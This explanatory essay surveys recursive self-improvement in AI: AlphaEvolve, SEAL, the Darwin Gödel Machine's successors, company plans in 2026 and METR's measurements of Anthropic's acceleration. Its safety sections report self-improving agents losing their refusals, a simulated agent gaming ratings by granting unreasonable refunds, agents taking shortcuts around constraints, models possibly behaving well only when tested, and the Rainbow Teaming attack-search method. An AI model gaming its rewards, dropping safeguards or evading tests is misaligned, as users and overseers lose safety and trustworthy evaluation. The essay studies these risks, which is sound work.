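The Darwin Gödel Machine improved a research prototype, but AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced the same month, improved software that Google was using to train its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve's user supplies a working program, marks the parts that can change and writes a scoring function. Two Gemini models suggest edits, the scoring function tests each new program, and promising programs go into a database that guides the next suggestions.

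The result closest to self-improvement involves matrix multiplication, a basic operation in training. Google's chips cut a large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made one important routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days instead of months, and it was easy to judge because tile size affects the speed of the multiplication but not its result.

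The drop from 23% to 1% illustrates why such loops don't easily run away. It implies that the routine took about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. Halving the training time would take about 69 savings of 1% each, from many different parts of the system.

AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power on average. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% for a common component of language models. By May 2026, Google was regularly using the system to help design its next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

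Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, which creates a feedback loop. Gemini makes training more efficient, which helps produce a better Gemini that finds further savings. This is recursive self-improvement only in a loose sense, since people choose the problems, write the scoring functions and decide which results to use. It is also slow, because each cycle has to wait for a new model or chip.

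### Models that write their own training material

SEAL (self-adapting language models) changes the model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare it to a student who learns from their own notes. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. A training program adjusts the weights to fit those notes, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Further training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of notes that led to better answers.

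| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before any practice at writing them | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after two rounds of practice | 47.0% |

The model scored only 0.7 points higher after studying its own notes than after studying GPT-4.1's, which is too small a difference to mean much, but the lead grew to 4.4 points when it studied 200 passages at once. So a small model can learn to write training material that works at least as well for it as material written by a much larger model.

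In another experiment, a model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% with practice. But the test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings. With settings chosen by humans, the model solved all eight.

SEAL also restricts how a model can modify itself. In principle a model could use any code to do this, but SEAL lets it choose only the training data and a few settings, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn from one passage after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

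### What happened to safety

A model that loses old facts as it learns new ones might also stop refusing dangerous requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several existing self-improving agents for this before and after they improved. The table shows two agents that did not change their weights. One accumulated notes from three rounds of coding tasks, and the other spent 20 rounds optimising the sequence of steps it used to write code.

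| Agent and test | Before | After | After an attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes: refused harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes: harmful requests succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Steps: refused harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Steps: harmful requests succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The fixes were short written instructions, such as one telling the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules. They helped, but neither agent became as safe as it had been at the start.

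The second agent's new procedure is to write three answers and pick the best one. The agent tends to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request is often the most dangerous. The procedure looks innocent, so a person reviewing the change could easily have approved it.

Changing the weights also made models less safe. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems. Safety declined in every model, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in the runs they followed for 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. An agent that had taught itself to use a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

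The damage can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it had learned that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed. The earlier illustration, which assumed a steady 1% risk at each rewrite, is therefore too simple, because one bad lesson can cause most of the harm.

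Some of the study's other figures are weaker evidence about self-improvement. Agents that built and reused tools produced unsafe results in 65.5% of cases, averaged over eight models. Even the most careful model rejected only 7% of outside programs containing hidden malicious code. Neither figure has a baseline from before the agent started to improve itself, so both may only show that the models were careless about security. Asking two of the models to check for danger before importing a program raised their refusal rates to almost 70%.

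The before-and-after results are stronger evidence. The researchers who built these agents meant no harm, but their score counted only completed tasks, and self-improvement made the agents less safe as a side effect. MIRI's argument that a goal-directed system will protect its goals is little reassurance here. These agents did not protect their habit of refusing, perhaps because it was never one of their goals or because they were not capable enough to notice that they were losing it.

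### Successors

Researchers have since mostly tried to improve on the Darwin Gödel Machine's search method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a late-2025 design co-authored by Schmidhuber, scores an agent by how well all its descendants perform, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system rewrite the procedure that decides what to improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that procedure was written by hand for coding, which limited its use elsewhere.

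*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share what they learn. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the worst of its five best agents scored 58.3%, compared with 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's best. On a 60-task test, this would be a difference of one task, but all five agents scored at least 58.3%, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

### Why there was no explosion

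All three systems that rewrote code relied on models whose weights they couldn't change. On the Polyglot benchmark, switching to a better model helped about as much as self-improvement. The starting agent solved 14.2% of the tasks with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 80 rounds of self-improvement raised this to 30.7%. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised it to 32% without any self-improvement, and the evolved agent did hardly better with Claude, at 33.3%. Most of the improvements the system had found for Polyglot were ones a better model didn't need. The improvements helped more on SWE-bench, where the evolved agent had a large lead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the model's abilities still limit what a better scaffold can do.

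SEAL could change its weights, but it depended on questions with known answers. The other systems also depended on fixed tests. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, and selecting programs for how well they fix Python bugs doesn't favor improvement at anything else. An intelligence explosion would require someone or something to keep supplying harder tests that measured the right abilities.

None of the systems improved faster as it went along, as it would if f were below 1. SEAL's gains shrank after two rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine levelled off quickly when only the starting agent made edits. The full version was still improving late in its run, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have found more improvements. But its better agents cost more to run than the starting one, so testing each new generation tended to become more expensive.

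Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version of the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the code that trains its own model. That would remove the most important limit, but fewer groups could afford the experiment. A small group could afford the $22,000 for a run of the current version, whereas training GPT-4 cost more than 4,000 times as much.

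## 2026: The companies that set out to build self-improving AI

In May 2026, Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion to build AI that improves itself. Jeff Clune, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers, had co-founded the company, and the funding was enough for him to try retraining models as well as rewriting code. The company was four months old, with fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI that improves* (2026).

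### Recursive's plan

Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs the company. His seven co-founders include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, who led teams on self-improvement at Google DeepMind. GV, Google's venture-capital arm and one of the two lead investors, says four of the company's employees also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

GV sums up the idea as "AI is code, and now AI can code". The first goal is a system with the abilities of "50,000 PhDs", which would work first on AI and then on drugs, batteries and fusion power. In the conference talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) called it a "Eureka machine" that would eventually make nearly all of humanity's future inventions. In 1965, Good made much the same claim about the ultraintelligent machine.

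Socher defines RSI strictly. In an interview, *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, he said that asking an AI to improve a letter or another machine-learning system is "just improvement". In RSI, the AI would work on itself, and the whole process of thinking of research ideas, implementing them and validating them would be automatic. At a conference in Lisbon, Socher added that such an AI would have access to everything that shapes a model, from the training data onwards, but would pursue goals that humans had set, according to Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva*.

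Recursive uses open-ended search to try to get past the ceiling on fixed tests. This kind of search keeps looking for new and different solutions instead of optimizing for a single target. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive was a simple version of this. GV writes that Recursive's system also learns to find its own limitations and write its own benchmarks.

This might remove the ceiling, but a system that writes its own tests also determines what counts as an improvement. Suppose its owners ask for a better coding assistant, and it writes tests that reward finishing tasks quickly. After many rounds, it could become very fast but stop refusing harmful requests, as the agents that Shao and colleagues studied did. Humans would still have set the goal, as Socher says, but the system's own tests would have determined what that goal meant in practice.

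### What Recursive has built

At its launch, Recursive had published no concrete technical results, as The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million to build self-improving* pointed out. The first ones came a month later, in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), and covered three tests:

- The first was to train a small language model as well as possible in five minutes on one graphics chip. The score measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The best earlier entry, by dozens of people and hundreds of their agents, scored 0.9372. Recursive's system scored 0.9109, about 3% lower.
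- The second was to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible. The system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, also about 3%.
- The third was to speed up 235 small programs that run on graphics chips. The system closed 18% of the gap between the previous best result and an estimate of what the hardware allows.

Recursive also reran the first test from a much cruder model, and its system still reached 0.9344, slightly better than the earlier entry. Recursive admits that this might not be independent discovery, since the AI models behind the system may already have known the tricks others had published.

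Recursive chose tests that have clear scores, allow quick experiments and make cheating fairly easy to catch. Even so, it had to remove some minor cheating from the earlier entry before comparing the two. These tests are a sensible place to start, but success on them is only weak evidence of ability in research without a clear score, which includes much of alignment.

In July, Recursive agreed to a $410 million deal for computing power, described in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*. In October it released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Flint has 40 billion weights but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each piece of text. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, the company's Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part of the work:

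1. It searched for the model's overall shape, starting from a design with 35 billion weights that used 3 billion at a time.
2. After training, it looked for ways to store the weights in less memory. It went against common practice by compressing the model's last layer to 4 bits per weight, and it recovered some of the lost accuracy by having the compressed model learn from the full one. The result scored within 0.7 points of the original.
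3. It wrote the code that runs Flint on particular chips. Nvidia, which is also an investor, said that this code made Flint 55% faster on one of its machines, Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reported.

Socher told Wired that AI had made and improved almost every aspect of the process, as quoted in Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido casi* (2026). Xataka calls Flint a first step with a lot of human work behind it. Both descriptions could be right, because an AI can help with almost every part of a project without doing most of the work.

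The self-improvement loop isn't closed, either. The Eureka Machine helped build Flint, but Flint or a later model would also have to improve the Eureka Machine. Recursive says it wants a research process that improves with each model it produces. Flint seems unlikely to improve the Eureka Machine, since Recursive warns that Flint may need more guidance than larger commercial models.

Flint could matter more to small groups. It solves 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real programming problems, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine finished at 50% on SWE-bench. Flint's licence lets anyone alter it, and nobody can cut off a copy on a laptop the way OpenAI could have cut off ChaosGPT.

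### What Recursive says about safety

Recursive's leaders disagree about how dangerous their work is. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune describes losing sleep over it, tells people who worry about self-improving AI that "I am one of you", and promises that Recursive will put safety and alignment first and "scale those efforts as needed". Clune has also co-written papers on the particular risks of open-ended search, which is creative and can surprise its designers.

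Socher told the Lisbon audience that the probability of superintelligence wiping everyone out is zero, and that there is no credible path to that outcome. He would ban harmful uses of AI, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not restrict the technology itself. He expects no sudden leap, because even a self-improving AI would need a lot of computing power and electricity, and that capacity takes time to build.

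The disagreement matters because it affects how much safety work a company decides is "needed". A chief executive who is certain that AI can't cause extinction has no reason to spend money on preventing it, though he may still fund work to prevent misuse. Clune doesn't name a test that would settle the disagreement or a result that would make the company stop.

Clune does describe some safety research, including Rainbow Teaming, which uses open-ended search to find prompts that make a model misbehave. It keeps a grid of prompts, sorted by the kind of harm and the style of attack. A language model rewrites a prompt from the grid, and the new version enters the grid if it works better than the old one. Developers can then train the model to resist these prompts. The method is good at finding many different faults, but only those that a prompt can trigger and a judge can recognise, so it would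 not catch a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

### Sakana AI and other new companies

Sakana AI, which helped to build the Darwin Gödel Machine and relies on testing, has set up an RSI Lab in Tokyo. The company's *Company info* lists Schmidhuber, whose own Gödel machine relied on proofs, as chief scientific adviser, with a role in the lab.

Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* sets out four phases. The company plans to first build models designed to act as agents, then use them in an "AI Scientist" that carries out whole research projects. An early version, described in a Nature paper in March 2026, already generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In the third phase, agents would write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. In the fourth, countries and institutions without huge computer clusters would use the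 same methods to build their own AI.

Sakana is betting that self-improvement can work with modest computing power. One of its systems, ShinkaEvolve, needed only 150 attempts to solve hard optimisation problems. If the bet succeeds, a small country would no longer need huge clusters to build self-improving AI, but neither would a cult or a criminal group. That would also weaken Socher's reassurance that progress will have to wait for new power stations and data centres.

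Sakana is more open than most about what has gone wrong so far. It has seen self-modifications that passed benchmarks and then failed in real use, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints. It calls these failures the central engineering problem of RSI and promises to publish negative results. It also promises to build in "verifiable safeguards" from the start, but doesn't explain what they are.

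Other new companies have said less. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes one, Noeri, as saying that most AI is "trained once and then frozen" and that the company will build systems that keep learning after release. Such systems would be harder to test, because a safety test before release can't cover what a model learns afterwards. Four prominent computer scientists left Google in August 2026 to automate the scientific method, according to *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026).

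### The largest developers

The companies that train the leading models have far more money than Recursive or Sakana, and most now talk openly about self-improvement.

In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced the intern on schedule, meeting the first goal by its own definition of an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI also said that rapid RSI was not necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices".

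OpenAI also rates how well each new model could speed up AI research. In the 2025 version of its rating framework, a "High" model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and a "Critical" model could do AI research without human help. The Random Archivist notes in *2027* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in November 2026.

Anthropic has made predictions but has not set a date. Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to create its own successor without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

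Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, under its safety plan, Anthropic intends to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development by the time its AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic didn't think it had reached that point. The independent evaluator METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as a year earlier, so these measures may already be due.

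At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis asked whether the "self-improvement loop that we're all working on" could close without a human in it. Brooke (2026) observes that Hassabis seemed to treat the decision to build the loop as already made. By October, Google co-founder Sergey Brin was saying the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models.

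Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each Grok model helped to build the next, with humans "gradually getting less and less in the loop". Grok comes from xAI, now SpaceX's AI division. Musk also gave the earliest date for full automation, saying it might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants a "humanist superintelligence" that works within limits and doesn't have a high degree of autonomy.

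Meta and the Chinese developers have been vaguer. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2025 letter that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. That September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence that ends with AI improving itself. By June 2026, Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American ones in self-improving AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026).

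| Company | Stated aim | Human control promised | Published safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | Superintelligence that improves itself and automates research | Humans set the goals | Promises to put safety first, with no stated stopping point |
| Sakana AI | RSI on modest computing power | Safeguards that people can verify | Open publication, including failures |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Going ahead must depend on keeping human control | A framework that rates each model's ability to speed up AI research |
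| Anthropic | No date; Claude does a growing share of AI research | Human supervision for now | Better security and monitoring by the time AI doubles the pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind | A self-improvement loop, perhaps with no human in it | Researchers and models work together for now | A framework with thresholds for AI that does AI research |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Fully automated model-building by 2027 | Less and less | A 2025 framework on misuse and loss of control |
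| Microsoft | A "humanist" superintelligence | Limits on the AI's autonomy | A 2025 framework that covers AI research ability |

These are mostly statements of intent, and outsiders can check very little of the work behind them. In the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving*, Perrigo (2026) wrote that even a look at how the companies are pursuing self-improving AI is rare. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, the policy researchers Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no system the companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. But they also found that the leading laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing power AI-directed experiments use, or how many improvements come from an AI's ideas.

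Sarma and colleagues point to a danger that already exists. An AI that does research inside a laboratory has an insider's access to the laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who tampered with that AI could subtly change the models it helps to build.

### Which sense of "on purpose" applies

None of these companies says it wants to cause harm or build an unaligned system, and they have customers, investors and employees who do not want to die.

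None of these companies says it is leaving alignment out, either. The usual reason for leaving it out is believing that the danger isn't real. Socher comes closest to that view, but Recursive has promised alignment work and Clune has done some. Musk's timetable leaves little room for delay, although a short timetable doesn't show that a company is ignoring safety.

Most of these companies belong in the third group, the builders who want alignment but go ahead while it is unsolved. OpenAI says so most plainly. Anthropic also fits, since it warns about losing control while giving Claude more of its research, and so does Recursive, according to Clune. Sakana calls its safety failures a problem it still has to solve. Google is harder to place because the only evidence is a few remarks by its leaders. Microsoft may not belong on the list, because it says it doesn't want an AI with that much autonomy.

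A company can also drift from the third group into the second. If alignment is still unsolved in March 2028, OpenAI will have to choose between missing its public deadline and building the automated researcher anyway. The choice will be harder if a rival has already built one.

### Why they go ahead, and what critics answer

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 20 of 25 AI researchers interviewed for one study called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told the Los Angeles Times that recursive self-improvement was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

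Clune's first reason for going ahead is that the benefits outweigh the risks. He argues that superintelligence could cure every disease and end poverty, and that people are dying while they wait. An opinion piece in Common Dreams questions whether any benefit could be worth a one-in-six chance of doom, which it says is the average researcher's estimate.

Delaying superintelligence would only postpone its cures, so building it now should be compared with building it later. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths, or about 7% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than seven percentage points, for example by halving a one-in-six risk. But the median researcher in a large 2023 survey by AI Impacts put the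 risk at only 5%, and on that figure even removing it completely would not justify the wait. Waiting would look much better if we included future generations or assumed that a new superintelligence would prevent fewer deaths.

Clune's second reason is that somebody will inevitably build self-improving AI, so careful people should be among the builders. People from several leading companies made a related point in a joint statement quoted by Clark, writing that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

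A commenter on a forum post about Anthropic's essay wrote that racing to RSI without solving alignment kills everyone, whoever wins. The evidence doesn't support that much certainty, but the comment points to a gap in Clune's argument. If nobody knows how to align the system, a careful builder is safer than a careless one mainly because it might stop, and Clune doesn't say when Recursive would stop. A new company also adds to the competitive pressure that its founders cite as a reason for joining the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, extra teams usually made a disaster more likely.

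The third reason is that self-improving AI could do safety research. OpenAI also hopes it will, but adds that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Somebody also has to check the research, which is difficult. The newsletter The Attack Surface points out that the most important scientific ideas have no answer key, and that even experienced researchers can't reliably pick them out in advance.

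A researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) thought AI was not yet good enough at judging its own results, even in programming, where developers still had to check its code line by line. If an AI can't judge its own work, the self-improvement loop might stop after one round, or it might continue and get worse, as the Self-Taught Optimizer did with a weak model. A failed test would usually reveal a problem in code, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a successor's goals are still the right ones.

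## 2026: How close AI is to building its own successor

No publicly disclosed AI can build its successor without help. But the best outside evidence suggests that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that most of the gain comes from using its own AI in research. How far away full recursive self-improvement is depends on which abilities are still missing and whether the pace keeps rising.

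### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence comes from METR, which runs on donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, and the work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff interviewed about 15 people and saw internal surveys, counts of code, test scores for unreleased models, and figures on the computing power used in training. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

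The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on one scale by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking all its evidence together, METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's team did not fully agree among themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

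Much of the evidence for a speed-up depends on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and the newer models raised it to 1.9. METR also repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, other sets of tests and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a result of about two.

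METR had figures on computing power for many areas of training, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. Anthropic's use of computing power was already growing before October 2025, so steady growth is part of the old trend, and only faster growth could make the line steeper.

Rodriguez describes a subtler objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord gets a speed-up of only 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. Ord's estimate of 1.4 is still within METR's own range.

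METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but probably couldn't have sustained it. The timing also fits, because the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. However, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic had earlier attributed its gains at Mythos Preview to human research, after interviewing the people involved. METR agrees that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

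If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Most of this is assistance rather than independent work. One researcher told METR that people find promising directions because they "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. By his summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though researchers did report early signs of such contributions at several stages of training.

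In return for access, METR let Anthropic black out anything in the report that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that Anthropic had also refused a few requests for data. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself finds hard to interpret.

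The published measurement relies on an index of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. It also treats every point on the index as an equal step. If a point near the top takes less real improvement than a point near the bottom, progress will seem to accelerate even when models are improving at a constant rate.

The index could also understate progress. Mathematics scores are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding than Epoch's does, and thinks coding matters more for starting a feedback loop.

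Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, which might mean Anthropic was partly catching up. But Tadepalli, the economist whose model separates efficiency from capability, tried to cast doubt on the result using public data and ended up convinced by it.

METR also checked Anthropic's statement in August that it had not yet reached the threshold in its safety plan of making two years of progress in one year. Using the company's private numbers, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times and concluded that the August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has reached the threshold.

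### Why code per engineer overstates progress

Anthropic's own figures are far more dramatic. In an October 2026 securities filing, it said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. The first figure below comes from the same filing.

| Measure | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 | 2024 | Over 45 times |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | Working without AI | About 12 times |
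| Speed of progress on Anthropic's capability index | Before October 2025 | 1.9 times |

The gap has better explanations than the difference in baselines. One is that coding is only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half reading, thinking and waiting for results. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the researcher would still finish projects only twice as fast.

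People also write more code when AI makes it easier, and the extra code is often worth less. For this reason, METR (2026) asked the 349 technical workers it surveyed about the value of AI's help separately from its speed. For example, a researcher might use AI to make an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand and that they might not have bothered to make otherwise. A commenter on a post by Kwa described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

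The post argues against discounting the code too heavily. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from an earlier Anthropic figure of eight times as much code per day and concluded that coding agents had probably more than doubled each researcher's output.

A simple version of the argument again assumes that coding is half of the work. If extra code can partly make up for less of everything else, a standard economic model implies that eight times as much code produces about 2.8 (√8) times as much research. If it can't, researchers have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

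Researchers who work faster still have to share computers with colleagues, so the company's overall progress speeds up less than its staff do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets one public forecasting model as implying that people must work about eight times as fast for overall progress to double. If the speed of progress rises with the cube root of people's speed, which would fit those two figures, staff working twelve times as fast would make progress about 2.3 times as fast.

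That is close to METR's estimate, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls in the company's Slack chat, and METR calls the polls very weak evidence.

People can also be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes METR's 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, who thought AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%. METR (2026) reports that the tools are much better now, but that trials of this kind have become less reliable, partly because many programmers no longer want to do tasks without AI.

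Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, which may overrate another Claude's work. The share also depends on how the company counts. If Claude led hundreds of routine experiments while humans made the few decisions that mattered most, the percentage could be high even if Claude did little to speed up progress.

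### The length of tasks that AI can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which doesn't depend on any company's internal records. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a model completes most one-hour tasks, half of the eight-hour tasks and hardly any week-long ones, its time horizon is eight hours.

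In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

METR earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months, so growth has become much faster, but most of that change happened before 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early that year, already put growth at about tenfold a year, which also means a doubling every 3.6 months. So time horizons grew very quickly during 2026, but their growth rate doesn't seem to have increased. In the doubling example, this would be an f of about 1. However, a trend fitted to a long series of models can hide a recent change, and the companies' best models may be missing from the series.

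AI capability can also grow faster for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and linked this to the arrival of reasoning models, which are built with a new method and work through a problem step by step before answering.

A 50% success rate is also much too low for many jobs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With an 80% chance of success on each task, the model would complete a project of ten 27-minute tasks without a failure only about 11% of the time, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes.

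Longer time horizons are harder to measure because few tests contain tasks that take people days. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Time horizons vary even more by type of work. METR (2026) cautions that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are scored automatically, that mistakes rarely have consequences, and that a model doesn't have to work with anyone else. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and that the sample was unrepresentative.

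*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives more direct evidence. It uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds much shorter time horizons than METR's tests do. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. This is probably the best public evidence against a very short timeline, though it applies less to Anthropic, which hasn't released data of the same quality.

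### Choosing the next experiment

An AI that builds its successor has to decide what to try as well as write the code. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tests part of this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research:

1. The model under test acts as the researcher. It proposes an experiment but doesn't write the code.
2. A second AI, the same one for every researcher, carries out the experiment and reports the result.
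3. The researcher draws conclusions and proposes another experiment, until it has used 40 hours on a high-end chip or 120 hours have passed.
4. The score depends on how much computing time the researcher needs to match the best human expert on that problem. At least two of the 24 experts tried each one.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a certain result, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17. The 95% interval for that ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

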